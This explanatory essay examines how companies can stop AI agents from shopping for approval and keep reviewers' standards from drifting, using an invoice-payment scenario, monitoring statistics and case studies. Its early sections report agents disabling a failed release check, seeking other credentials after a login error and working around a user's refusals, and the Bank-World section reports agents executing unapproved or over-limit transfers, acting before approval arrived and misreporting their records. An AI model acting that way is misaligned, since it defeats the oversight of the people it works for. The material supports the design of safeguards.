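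Of the three professions, medicine gives the best evidence about a remedy, because states that require people to read the record can be compared with states that only keep one. The comparison suggests that to stop an agent from shopping for approval, a company has to make the next reviewer read earlier refusals before ruling, and that storing them in a database isn't enough.

### What an agent does after a refusal

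One of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described debugging a program with Codex in a mode where the agent was supposed to ask permission. The practitioner refused several requests. After a while the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner believed it had found a way around the refusals. This is one person's recollection, and the researchers had no log to check it against.

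The agent may have done nothing wrong. Developers design agents to look for another route when a user blocks the first one, and users often want that. If a user won't let an agent read a file of passwords, the agent might find a way to finish the job without a password, which is a sensible response, or it might try to get the password from somewhere else, which defeats the purpose of the refusal. A one-word "deny" doesn't specify which of these the user has ruled out. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools let users choose between refusing a single action and refusing a whole approach.

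Developers have recorded clearer cases. In one incident that Anthropic adapted from its internal log, an agent failed an automatic check before releasing software and tried again with the check switched off. In another, an agent met a login error partway through a task and looked for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In both cases, the first refusal came from software, not a reviewer. Anthropic says a common cause of such behaviour is overeagerness, in which the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve.

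These agents changed the request or the route until something let them through, which has much the same effect as taking the same question from person to person. It is also harder to spot, because a log would list the attempts as different actions.

Anthropic uses a model to review Claude Code's actions. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block. According to Anthropic, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and brings in a person. If no person is available, it ends the session.

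The limit of three is worth having, but overreaching actions can still get through before it applies. In the test described earlier, this reviewer missed 17% of them. If an agent made three such attempts and each had an independent 17% chance of approval, the formula gives a 43% chance that at least one would succeed. The true figure is probably lower for near-identical attempts, since the same model is likely to refuse again for the same reason. It could be higher if the agent finds an action that the reviewer is bad at judging.

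The reviewer also appears to judge each attempt without seeing its earlier refusals. Anthropic's system returns a refusal to the agent as the result of its attempted action, and it removes such results from what the reviewer receives. This protects the reviewer from text an attacker may have planted in results, but it leaves the running count of refusals as the only measure of the agent's persistence.

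### Stopping shopping without abolishing appeal

The simplest remedy is to make refusals binding. In the example with strict and lenient reviewers, this cuts the chance of a wrong approval from 41% to 10%. But it also makes every mistaken refusal permanent. Anthropic's reviewer blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, yet an agent that takes 250 harmless actions subject to review has a 63% chance of at least one mistaken block. If each block ended the session, most long tasks would not finish. If the agent can continue, most of these mistakes cause only a short delay.

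A company could instead give each request an owner, a single reviewer who handles every later version of it. The requester then can't choose reviewers, and the owner knows about the earlier refusals. The company can still rotate reviewers between requests. The weakness is that the outcome depends on who the owner is. With the reviewers in the example, half of requesters would face someone who never gives way, while the other half would succeed two times in three if they asked five times.

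Another safeguard is to let someone other than the requester decide whether a change of reviewer is justified. Company boards have audit committees that are supposed to do this. In Lennox's American data, these committees approved 38% of the dismissals he attributed to shopping and 65% of the others, so they seem to have recognised the problem. Companies dismissed the auditors even when the committee disapproved, and independent members were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved. The data cover only dismissals that went ahead, so they can't show how many the committees prevented.

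A disclosure rule lets the requester ask again but requires them to tell the next reviewer about the earlier refusals. In *Expert Shopping Considered Again*, Ross describes an English court taking this approach in a complex, high-value medical claim. The judge accepted that the claimant was shopping for an expert, but also that she had good reason to want a second opinion. The court let her rely on the new expert's evidence on condition that she disclose the unfavourable reports.

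The FDA's request for comments was similarly careful to separate the two issues. It pointed out that the inspectors had never objected to challenging a refusal or seeking a second review. Their concern was that the second board might not know about the first board's doubts. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards* (2002) also listed problems with disclosure that apply just as well to agents:

- Requiring disclosure of refusals but not approvals presumes that refusals are more likely to be correct.
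- A board might copy the ruling of a prestigious predecessor, or refuse a sound proposal just to protect itself.
- An earlier ruling is hard to weigh without its reasons, and boards did not generally have to record their reasons for approving a study.
- The agency would struggle to enforce the rule, because it would not know about the earlier reviews either.

The last problem is easier to solve for agents, since approval software can automatically attach earlier refusals to a request without relying on the agent to mention them. A provisional ruling, as suggested for the contractor, would limit copying. A reviewer who still wants to approve the request after reading the refusals should respond to the reasons given for them.

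The way earlier rulings count in an appeal makes a large difference. Suppose reviewers approve 10% of bad requests and refuse 10% of good ones, and their errors are again independent.

| Rule after a first refusal | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 10% | 10% |
| One more reviewer, whose approval is enough | 19% | 1% |
| Up to four more reviewers, any of whom can approve | 41% | almost none |
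| Two more reviewers, who must both approve | 10.9% | 1.9% |

The last rule corrects about four in five mistaken refusals and lets through hardly any extra bad requests, because a single favourable ruling can't cancel an unfavourable one. Each appeal requires two more reviews, which is reasonable for a payment permission but not for every command a coding agent runs. The rule also depends on someone other than the requester choosing the two reviewers. If the requester could pick two of the lenient ones from the earlier example, a bad request would win its appeal 4% of the time instead of 1%.

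All of these remedies require the company to recognise a repeated request. The agent's July request, for one-off orders that matched a purchase order, could be a rewording of the one the clerk refused in May, or an improved version that meets her objection. Software that compares only amounts and supplier names can't distinguish the two, but a reviewer could if the clerk had written down whether she was refusing those particular payments or any unsigned payment without a contract.

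## Records and reference cases that keep the original standard visible

By October, the agent's list of permissions shows a $2,000 limit but not the policy, the earlier exceptions or the refusals behind it. Approval software could record all of this with little extra work for reviewers, so the company could check later rulings against the $1,000 policy.

### What a log entry needs to contain

A full decision log would hold the three rulings like this:

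| | March | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | pay recurring bills up to $1,200 unsigned | pay one-off orders up to $1,500 unsigned | pay orders up to $2,000 unsigned if a discount would lapse |
| Original standard | signature above $1,000 | signature above $1,000 | signature above $1,000 |
| Precedent relied on | none | March ruling | July ruling |
| Step from the last limit | $200 (20%) | $300 (25%), contract no longer needed | $500 (33%), supplier can be new |
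| Cumulative distance from $1,000 | $200 (20%) | $500 (50%) | $1,000 (100%) |
| Reason | contract fixes the amount | purchase order shows that somebody agreed to the spending | waiting would cost $38 |
| Reviewer | clerk | contractor | model, with its version |
| Earlier refusals | none | two in May, by the clerk | two in May, by the clerk |
| Expires | no date set | no date set | no date set |
| What the agent then did | paid the cleaners $1,040 | paid $1,430 for a printing order | paid a new supplier $1,900 |

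Each step raises the previous limit by at most a third, but the total increase over the original limit reaches 100%. The log also needs to list dropped conditions, because the percentages don't capture them.

The record should give the wording and date of the original standard, so that if the finance director deliberately changes the policy, reviewers can measure later entries against the new figure.

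Reasons need enough detail for a stranger to test them. "Low risk" would fit all three rulings, but "the contract fixes the amount" clearly doesn't cover one-off orders.

### Whether the agent did what the reviewer approved

A log that stops at the ruling shows what the agent did only if the agent waits for permission and keeps to it. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) used two simulated banks to test whether agents do this. In half of the benchmark's 50 tasks, the agent works with a simulated manager who approves or refuses requests through a queue. Four models (Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol) each attempted every task eight times.

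Rupawalla audited approvals in nine of the tasks with a manager. The agents carried out 316 actions that needed approval, which were fee waivers and any loan payment, transfer or draw above $25,000. Rupawalla looked for an earlier approval that matched each action's amount, target and context, and used each approval for at most one action. 41 actions had no matching approval. Each was in a different attempt, so 16% of the 255 attempts with actions that needed approval included an unapproved one.

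That count includes 31 cases in which the agent had no earlier approval and five in which it exceeded the approved amount. In the other five, Sol paid $33,953.34 to settle a truck loan for which the manager had approved $33,973.81. The lower sum was the correct payoff, but the benchmark requires payments to match the approved amount exactly. The invoice agent's limits are ceilings, so those five payments would comply with its rules, leaving 36 attempts, or 14%.

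The models also differed widely, from no mismatches in 67 attempts for Grok to 17 in 64 for Gemini. Nine simulated tasks aren't enough to estimate how often mismatches occur at real banks. The results do suggest that a company could have a spotless record of rulings while its agent ignores some of them. They aren't evidence of lenient reviewers, because the manager hadn't approved what the agents did.

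Times matter as well as amounts, because six matching approvals arrived only after the agent had acted. In one run, the manager approved a transfer of $43,650. The Gemini agent then found evidence for $51,800, submitted a new request, read that it was still pending, and transferred the $51,800 anyway. The manager approved the new request three minutes later. Without the times, the log would contain an approved request for $51,800 and a matching transfer, and the transfer would appear to have been approved beforehand.

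The software that runs the agent can prevent some of this. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) says such software should give every action an identifier and use it to match results to actions, because matching by order fails when a later action finishes first. It should also log actions with outside effects before they run, so that a crash can't erase the record, and keep standing permissions where the model can't change them. Joshi's own program followed these three rules but failed 14 of the 30 items on the full checklist, and only Joshi assessed it.

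Agents also keep poor records. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent rewrote a review note in 31 of 32 attempts and dropped its statement that the supporting documents were already attached. In another task, a Grok agent correctly reported that the manager had waived $138.40 in fees, but left instructions that allowed a waiver of $250. The last line of each log entry should therefore come from the payment system, not the agent's report, and somebody should check that the permission in the settings matches the ruling.

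### Fixed comparison, cumulative limits and expiry dates

Before a reviewer decides, the approval screen can show how far the request is from both the policy limit and the last approval. In October, it would have shown that the $2,000 permission was 100% above the policy limit and 33% above the July limit. The reviewer would then have to give a reason for the gap from the policy limit. A $38 discount might justify going slightly over $1,500, but it's a weak reason to double the policy limit.

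Showing the original standard may change little by itself. NASA's no-debris requirement was still in force when reviewers cleared STS-113, and Rupawalla's agent transferred the $51,800 less than two minutes after reading that its request was pending. Comparing each ruling with the original standard works only if a reason that addresses only the latest step counts as incomplete, and someone sends back rulings that rely on one.

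A *cumulative limit* caps how far reviewers can move the standard in total. Suppose the finance director lets them raise the $1,000 limit by up to 30% overall. The clerk's ruling in March uses 20 points of that allowance. The request the contractor reviews in July would bring the total to 50%, so he can't grant it and has to send it to the director with the log. She then decides whether she would raise the limit from $1,000 to $1,500 in one step, and on what evidence. If each reviewer instead raised the previous limit by 2%, the 14th increase would take the total past 30% and go to the director.

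The cumulative increase must be measured from $1,000, even after she approves a higher level, until she changes the policy itself. If the count restarted at each newly approved level, the cumulative limit would no longer cap the total increase, and three rounds of 30% would take $1,000 to almost $2,200. She also needs a cap on the number of exceptions in force, because dropping the known-supplier condition loosens the policy without adding to the percentage.

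An exception with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it. The clerk had meant to review her permission in June. If it had expired on June 30, the contractor would have found only the $1,000 policy in July, and the request for $1,500 would have looked like a 50% increase instead of 25%. Expiry also makes lenient rulings less permanent, which weakens the drift toward leniency that occurs when only approvals become precedents.

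People can still renew an expiring exception out of habit. Mulloy's waivers of the O-ring launch constraint each expired after one flight, but he issued six in a row. Expiry helps only if whoever renews an exception has to justify it against the original standard, with evidence gathered since the last renewal. Because that takes time, short expiry dates suit a few broad permissions better than hundreds of trivial ones.

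### Old examination answers and new markers

The log records how much approvals have changed, but not whether today's reviewers would rule differently from earlier ones on the same request. Examination boards have long had a similar problem. If average marks for written answers rise over eight years, pupils may be writing better or markers may have become more generous.

*Trend scoring* gives old answers to new markers to tell whether a change in scores comes from the answers or the marking. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American schoolchildren, keeps scored answers from earlier years. It uses some of them to decide whether new markers are ready to start. During live marking, its electronic system presents others to the current markers, and staff compare the new scores with the old ones. In 2020, markers of a reading test for nine-year-olds rescored answers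 from 2012. Because the old answers haven't changed, a consistent difference in scores suggests a change in the marking.

The National Center for Education Statistics page *t statistics* describes a strict response to such differences. If the average gap between old and new scores was too large relative to its margin of error, markers had to stop until the trainer and supervisor agreed on a plan, usually a discussion of sample answers or retraining. The rule allowed false alarms in about 15% of comparisons where the scoring was consistent, which is tolerable when an alarm leads only to some discussion and a delay.

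NAEP also updates its scoring notes after each round, so later trainers know how earlier ones handled unusual answers. A new invoice reviewer would get similar help from the clerk's reasons.

Standards can stay fairly stable in a programme that monitors its markers. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay markers became slightly stricter on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. Measurement Inc. is a testing company summarising a journal study, and stable scores don't prove that the monitoring kept them stable. Still, the result is evidence that not every long succession of reviewers drifts far.

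A poor choice of old cases can make standards seem to have drifted when they haven't. Suppose November's reviewers are as strict as March's, but all reviewers are a little inconsistent, so November's reverse 10% of old approvals and 10% of old refusals. If the company gives them 90 old approvals and 10 old refusals, they approve 82 cases instead of 90 and seem stricter. If it gives them 10 approvals and 90 refusals, they approve 18 instead of 10 and seem more lenient.

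*Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) showed that the usual agreement rate and test of average differences can both mislead in this way. The NCES rule relied on a test of average differences. In *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) recommend a comparison that allows for ordinary inconsistency, but it requires a second marker to have scored some answers in the original year. Among answers that the first marker scored the same, analysts compare the second marker's scores with the new markers' scores. In their simulations, this method detected drift well, while the usual analysis did not.

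For the invoice agent, a colleague would independently rule on a sample of the clerk's requests in March. The company would then compare how often that colleague reversed the clerk's approvals with how often November's reviewers do.

The standard can also shift when one model reviewer replaces another, and the company can check for this by running every old request through the new model before it takes over. A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the standard has stayed the same, because the remaining disagreements can all lean one way. Rupawalla had both Sol and Opus grade the same 800 attempts at the tasks with a manager, and they agreed on 96.4% of the criteria. But Gemini's average score was 0.510 with Sol as the grader and 0.571 with Opus, enough to move it from second place to first.

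### Planted threats in baggage screening

Trend scoring is less reliable if reviewers know they are marking old cases, because they may take more care than usual. Airports test their screeners during live work. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious, and the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. It records a hit or a miss, and after a hit the screener examines the bag again without the fake threat. European Union rules require extra training for screeners who miss too many of these images.

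*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted threat images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners caught the item in 79% of the covert tests, and those whose hit rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching it. Planted cases can therefore measure something useful about real work, though hit rates were higher on the planted images than in the covert tests.

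In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener were enough to distinguish individual screeners' performance with a basic level of reliability. By the last half-year it took 189, because hit rates had risen so far that most screeners scored close to the maximum. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had begun to recognise the images, at least 10% of which the airport replaced each year.

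The airport planted threats in about 3% of bags, so a screener had to check roughly 3,400 bags to see a hundred planted threats. A developer who rules on a hundred agent actions a day would review that many actions in seven weeks. An accounts clerk who rules on a few permissions a month would never reach that number, so a small company would have to pool results and track its reviewers as a group.

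Some planted images are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. They found visible errors, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, in 24% of the images and an implausible situation in 26%. In all, 34% had at least one of these problems. Most of those were images of threats projected onto loose items in a tray, where 65% had a problem, compared with 8% for threats projected onto bags. A screener who learned to look for these errors could score well without searching properly for weapons.

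AI systems can also suspect that they are being tested. During the development of Bank-World, one agent described an email as "likely planted" and questioned whether the task was a trap. Rupawalla removed the most conspicuous cues. A test request for a model reviewer similarly needs plausible suppliers and the same format and timing as live requests.

The airport's system also couldn't distinguish false alarms from justified searches, such as those of bags with too much liquid. A screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect hit rate. A company that plants only bad requests could likewise reward reviewers for flagging everything, so its reference cases should include requests that reviewers ought to approve.

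### Reference cases for an agent's reviewers

To measure drift, reference cases need to be close to the original limit. A reviewer who would always refuse a plainly dangerous command, like the one Anthropic's testers received, might still waive the signature on a $1,040 bill. The finance director could write a set of borderline requests in February, before anyone grants an exception, and record the correct ruling on each under the policy. During live work, the software would insert one of these requests, record the reviewer's ruling and block any resulting payment or new permission.

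The answers can drift too. In examination marking, experts set the benchmark scores for such checks, according to Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency*. If the company's experts revised their answers each year to match current practice, reviewers could pass every test while they and the experts moved away from the policy. The February answers should stay fixed unless the policy changes.

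Drift can also make a test case recognizable. By October, a request to pay a $1,040 cleaning bill would look odd to a reviewer, because the March permission already covers it and it would normally not need review. Open rescoring is better for cases like this. The company would give the October reviewer the March request, with only the information the clerk had, and ask for a ruling under the policy. Unmarked test cases would still be useful just beyond the current permissions, where real requests arrive.

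Telling reviewers the correct answer afterwards could also balance the one-sided feedback they get from suppliers. But it might not make them stricter, because feedback on both kinds of error had the opposite effect in Lyu and colleagues' dot experiment. The company would therefore have to keep measuring.

### Whether past rulings should come first

A shared log might spread the looser standard it's supposed to expose. A reviewer who reads "$1,500, approved" before considering a request for $2,000 may compare it with $1,500 rather than the original standard. Newcomers in MacNeil and Sherif's dark-room experiment similarly picked up the group's exaggerated estimates.

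Hiding the log would also hide the clerk's refusals and her reasons. Shared prescription records reduced misuse only where doctors had to check them. The company can keep the log and change when reviewers see it.

If the reviewer reads the log of earlier decisions first, she rules only once. This is quick, and she can turn down a request straight away if a colleague had good grounds for refusing it. But nobody can tell later what she would have decided without the precedents.

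If the reviewer rules before seeing precedents, she reads the request, the supporting documents and the finance policy, then enters a provisional ruling with a reason. The software then shows her the earlier approvals and refusals. She confirms or changes her ruling and names the earlier decision that persuaded her, and the log keeps both rulings. If provisional refusals often become approvals, and reviewers usually cite the most recent approval, the company has evidence that precedent is loosening its standard.

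This order may introduce its own bias. A reviewer who has provisionally approved a case might defend that approval even after reading a sound refusal. She could also miss a problem that only the history reveals, such as a supplier's earlier fraud, and give it too little weight when she reads the history later.

The dark-room experiments don't show which effect is larger, because the order didn't vary and newcomers had no written standard to consult. A company could find out by randomly assigning requests to each order and comparing the final rulings with the policy. It should include some reference cases among the requests, since a lower approval rate could mean either more accurate rulings or more mistaken refusals.

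When the reviewer is a model, the company can keep its first answer from influencing its second. It can make one call with only the policy and the request, and a separate call that adds the history but not the first answer. Each version needs several runs, because identical calls can produce different verdicts.

Asking for two rulings makes most sense for requests that create a standing permission, where one lenient approval can affect hundreds of later actions.

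## Detecting drift statistically in a decision log

Suppose an auditor rechecks 200 of the company's rulings each quarter against the $1,000 policy. A year ago he found 10 lenient rulings, and this quarter he found 20. The finance director needs to know whether her reviewers have loosened their standards or the difference is due to chance. She would also have preferred to find out sooner.

### Ten reviewers with two mistakes each

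Suppose ten reviewers made 20 of the rulings each. If the true rate of lenient rulings has risen from 5% to 10%, each reviewer now makes two on average instead of one. Nobody could tell this from one reviewer's record, because 26% of reviewers would make two or more lenient rulings at the old rate, and 39% would make one or none at the new rate.

The pooled record is much clearer. At the old rate, 200 rulings would contain ten lenient ones on average, and the chance of 20 or more is about 0.3%. The advantage of pooling also shows when the director has to choose a rule in advance:

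| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarms at a 5% rate | Chance of catching a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer has four or more lenient rulings in 20 | 1.6% | 13% |
| All reviewers together have 18 or more in 200 | 1.2% | about 70% |

Pooling works best when all the reviewers loosen together. If one reviewer's rate of lenient rulings rises from 5% to 30% while the other nine stay at 5%, the pooled count rises only from ten to about 15, and a count that high would occur about 8% of the time even if no one had changed. That reviewer's own record would show about six lenient rulings in 20, which would have a 1 in 3,000 chance of happening at the old rate. The director therefore needs to check both the pooled log and the individual records.

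### Counting lenient rulings instead of approvals

Approval software can report the approval rate automatically, whereas an audit takes someone's time. But the approval rate depends on both how strict reviewers are and which requests they receive. Suppose reviewers approve 98% of routine requests and 50% of borderline ones. If borderline requests fall from 20% to 10% of the total, the approval rate rises from 88% to 93%, even though the reviewers' standards haven't changed.

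The count of lenient rulings has to come from an auditor who applies the original standard to past rulings, or from reference cases with agreed answers. The auditor should pick rulings at random, because if he examines only those that look odd, his count will depend on what he finds odd. His mistakes can also make a rise look smaller than it is. If he catches 80% of lenient rulings and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones, a real rise from 5% to 10% appears in his figures as 5.9% to 9.8%.

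### Adding up the evidence one ruling at a time

Comparing quarters means waiting for the quarter to end. Repeating the test after every ruling would be faster, but with enough tests, even people who perform exactly as expected will eventually look unusual by chance. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes this problem in monitoring death rates among doctors' patients. Munitions factories had the same problem during the Second World War, and statisticians developed methods that allow for it.

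One of these methods is the *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM. E. S. Page developed it in 1954 for industrial production (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000, *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*). It compares two hypotheses after every ruling, here that the rate of lenient rulings is still 5% and that it has risen to 10%.

A lenient ruling is twice as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first. A correct ruling is slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.90/0.95. Multiplying these factors together over many rulings gives the weight of evidence for the higher rate. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each ruling t adds a fixed weight w to a running total S:

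S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + w_t)

with w = ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.693 for a lenient ruling and w = ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054 for a correct one. One lenient ruling outweighs about 13 correct ones. The chart signals when S reaches a threshold, say 4.

The total can't fall below zero. *Debate*, an article comparing charts for surgeons, explains that this floor lets the chart pick up a deterioration quickly, even after a long run of good results. Without it, two years of strict reviewing could push the total far below zero, and later lenient rulings would have to bring it back up before the chart could signal drift.

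If the true rate is 10%, the total rises by 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054 = 0.0207 per ruling on average. A steady climb to 4 would then take about 190 rulings. The real average is nearer 160, because the floor at zero cancels some of the early falls. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change, as these approximate calculations show:

| Threshold | Average rulings between false alarms, at a 5% rate | Average rulings until a signal, at a 10% rate |
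|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,300 | 110 |
| 4 | 3,900 | 160 |
| 5 | 11,000 | 210 |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 cuts false alarms by almost 90% but doesn't quite double the delay. At a threshold of 4, a company that audits 20 rulings a month would take eight months to detect drift and get a false alarm about every 16 years. If it audited 200 a month, it would detect drift in less than a month but get a false alarm about every year and a half.

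Steiner and colleagues cite a proof that no other chart with the same interval between false alarms detects the specified change faster on average than one using these logarithmic weights. The advantage holds only for that change. If the rate rises from 5% to 7% instead of 10%, this chart takes nearly 600 audited rulings to signal, because the total tends to fall when the rate is below about 7.2%.

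### Running the chart on the O-ring table

The damage table compiled by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) provides historical data for testing the chart. A flight counts as a problem if hot gas damaged, heated or got past an O-ring in a field joint or a nozzle joint. The test uses an acceptable problem rate of 10%, a rate to detect of 50% and a threshold of 5. With these rates, each problem has a weight of ln(0.5/0.1) = +1.609 and each clean flight has a weight of ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.588.

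| Flight | Joint problem | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (STS-1) | no | 0 |
| 2 (STS-2) | yes | 1.61 |
| 3 (STS-3) | no | 1.02 |
| 4 (STS-4) | unknown, boosters lost at sea | skipped |
| 5 (STS-5) | no | 0.43 |
| 6 (STS-6) | heat only | 2.04 |
| 7 (STS-7) | no | 1.46 |
| 8 (STS-8) | no | 0.87 |
| 9 (STS-9) | no | 0.28 |
| 10 (41-B) | yes | 1.89 |
| 11 (41-C) | yes | 3.50 |
| 12 (41-D) | yes | 5.11 |

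The chart signals at mission 41-D, which flew in August 1984, 17 months before Challenger's last launch. Without a reset, the total would have reached 17.8 by January 1986.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because these settings come from someone who knows how the story ends. Other reasonable choices move the date:

| Choice | First signal |
|---|---|
| 10% against 50%, as above | 41-D, August 1984 |
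| Heat without erosion on STS-6 doesn't count | 51-C, January 1985 |
| Lost boosters on STS-4 count as clean | 51-C, January 1985 |
| 10% against 30% | 51-D, April 1985 |
| 25% against 75% | 51-G, June 1985 |
| Field joints only, heat counts | 51-C, January 1985 |
| Field joints only, heat doesn't count | none |

The first acceptable rate may also be too low. If the joints had problems on 10% of flights, the chart would give a false alarm about once in 1,000 flights. But two of the first eight recovered flights had problems, and at a steady 25% it would give one about every 45 flights. The 25% row allows for this higher rate and still gives a signal seven months before the accident.

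Both field-joint rows concern the type of joint that failed on Challenger. In those rows, whether the chart signals depends on how the analyst classifies one flight, 41-C, where a field-joint ring showed heat but no erosion. The strong signal in the first table comes largely from the nozzle joints, and NASA's managers thought their explanation for the worst nozzle damage didn't apply to the field joints. A chart could have shown them that the damage was becoming more common, but they would still have had to decide which joints to group together.

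This chart also tracks damage to hardware, so it can't show whether anyone's standards changed. A 10% allowance makes sense only to someone who has already abandoned the design's assumption of no damage.

### Moving averages and guaranteed false-alarm rates

A CUSUM total of 3.5 means little to a manager. An *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, gives her an estimate of the current rate instead. Each ruling pulls the estimate a small step towards itself:

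Z_t = Z_{t−1} + λ(x_t − Z_{t−1})

where x is 1 for a lenient ruling and 0 for a correct one. With λ = 0.01 and an estimate of 5%, a lenient ruling raises the estimate to 5.95% and a correct one lowers it to 4.95%. A ruling loses half its influence after 69 more. At a constant rate of 5%, the estimate's standard deviation settles at about 1.5 points, so an alarm three standard deviations up would sit at 9.6%.

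The EWMA has no floor at zero evidence, so if a strict period has brought the estimate down to 2%, it has further to rise before anyone notices a new loosening. Researchers have nevertheless adapted the EWMA for hospitals. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* lists a version by Steiner and Jones that is useful because it gives continuing estimates. A company could display the EWMA on its dashboard and use the CUSUM to trigger alarms.

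The false-alarm figures for both charts assume that rulings are independent and that each has the same known chance of being lenient. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) sets out a family of charts that need weaker assumptions. They can be understood as a series of bets. Before each ruling, an imaginary gambler bets that it will be lenient. His money doubles if he is right and shrinks to 0.947 of its value if he is wrong. At a true rate of 5% the bet is fair, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1, and at any lower rate he loses on average.

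Nobody knows when a change might begin, so a new gambler joins with $1 before every ruling, and the chart tracks everyone's combined money M:

M_t = (M_{t−1} + 1) × L_t

where L is 2 or 0.947. As long as the rate stays at or below 5%, the combined money grows by at most $1 per ruling on average, the dollar that the newest gambler brought. Reaching $4,000 must therefore take at least 4,000 rulings on average. A director who puts the alarm there has a guaranteed minimum for the average time to a false alarm, and she doesn't need to know whether the true rate is 5%, 3% or something that wanders between them.

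The method also works with graded audits. If the auditor scores each ruling from 0 (correct) to 1 (a serious breach), L becomes 1 + 1.05 × (score − 0.05), and a score of 0.5 multiplies the money by about 1.47. If the director doesn't know whether to look for a rise to 7% or to 20%, she can run several charts with different bets and average them. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review of the field, notes that averaging keeps the same control over false alarms. The averaged chart usually takes somewhat longer to detect a change than a CUSUM tuned to exactly that change.

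The guarantee still requires that the next ruling have at most a 5% chance of being lenient, whatever has happened so far. That condition fails if a single model reviews every request and gives the same wrong answer to 50 copies of one invoice. The 50 rulings amount to one mistake, so the auditor should group them before entering them in any of these charts.

### Allowing for harder requests

An audit removes the worst effect of case mix but not all of it, because reviewers make more mistakes on hard requests. Suppose they wrongly approve 2% of routine requests and 30% of borderline ones. If borderline requests rise from 10% to 30% of the total, the overall rate of wrong approvals goes from about 5% to about 10%, the same doubling as before, even though every reviewer is as strict as last year.

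Surgeons have a similar problem, since some operate on sicker patients. Steiner and colleagues adjusted the CUSUM for this, using 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998. They estimated each patient's risk of dying within 30 days from a standard score based on age, diabetes, kidney function and other factors known before surgery. The risk ranged from 2.5% to 86%. They then set the chart to detect a doubling of the odds of death, whatever the starting odds.

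If a case has an expected failure rate p and the chart is designed to detect odds of failure R times as high, a failure adds ln[R/(1 − p + Rp)] to the total and a success adds ln[1/(1 − p + Rp)]. The death of a patient in the lowest risk group added 0.67, while a death in a much riskier group added only 0.26. For the invoices, with R = 2, a lenient ruling adds 0.67 on a routine request and 0.43 on a borderline one.

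Two signals disappeared once Steiner and colleagues adjusted for the patients' risk. Only 2.5% of trainee surgeons' patients died, compared with 6.6% overall, and an unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that the trainees were doing unusually well. An experienced surgeon's unadjusted chart signalled poor performance before the end of 1994. The trainees had easier cases, and when an operation ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record. A manager who takes over difficult requests from a clerk would look lenient in the same way.

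Steiner and colleagues also measured how much the choice of weights matters. They set two charts to give a false alarm every 9,600 patients on average, or roughly every nine years at that centre. When the odds of death doubled, the chart with logarithmic weights took 215 patients to signal, while the chart that added up actual minus expected deaths took 485.

They ran a second chart alongside the first to detect a halving of the odds. For the invoices, fewer lenient rulings would be welcome unless they fell only because reviewers were refusing everything, so the director would also want a chart of wrongful refusals.

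### Shipman and Bristol

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients before his arrest in 1998. According to Spiegelhalter and Best, a risk-adjusted CUSUM of his patients' deaths could in theory have raised an alarm at the end of 1985. Nobody could have run it, because data on the death rates of individual family doctors had never been available.

The 1985 date is also the more favourable of two. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003), the study behind the claim, found that the alarm would have come in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and comparison used. Twelve years is a large gap for a method meant to detect problems quickly, and it comes entirely from the choice of what to count and what to expect.

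The same study examined heart surgery on babies at the Bristol Royal Infirmary from 1984 to 1995. The method could have raised an alarm there after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published, presumably because the register provided figures from other hospitals for comparison. In a third set of data, on London surgeons performing adult heart surgery, the method found no significant departure from expected results. The Bristol case is a reason to take the expected rate from outside the group under review, since a hospital that compares itself only with its own past can be consistently worse than others without showing a change.

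In the early 1990s, a single year's figures would have been a weak signal in Shipman's case. Plus' *Could maths have caught Shipman* describes a scale on which a typical doctor's yearly result averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With about ten extra deaths a year, Shipman averaged 1.7, and every year some innocent doctors would exceed that. Four such years in a row would be much harder to explain by chance, because their combined result is 3.4 standard deviations above normal. By 1998, with nearly 40 extra deaths, his result for a single year was 6.6, which was enough on its own.

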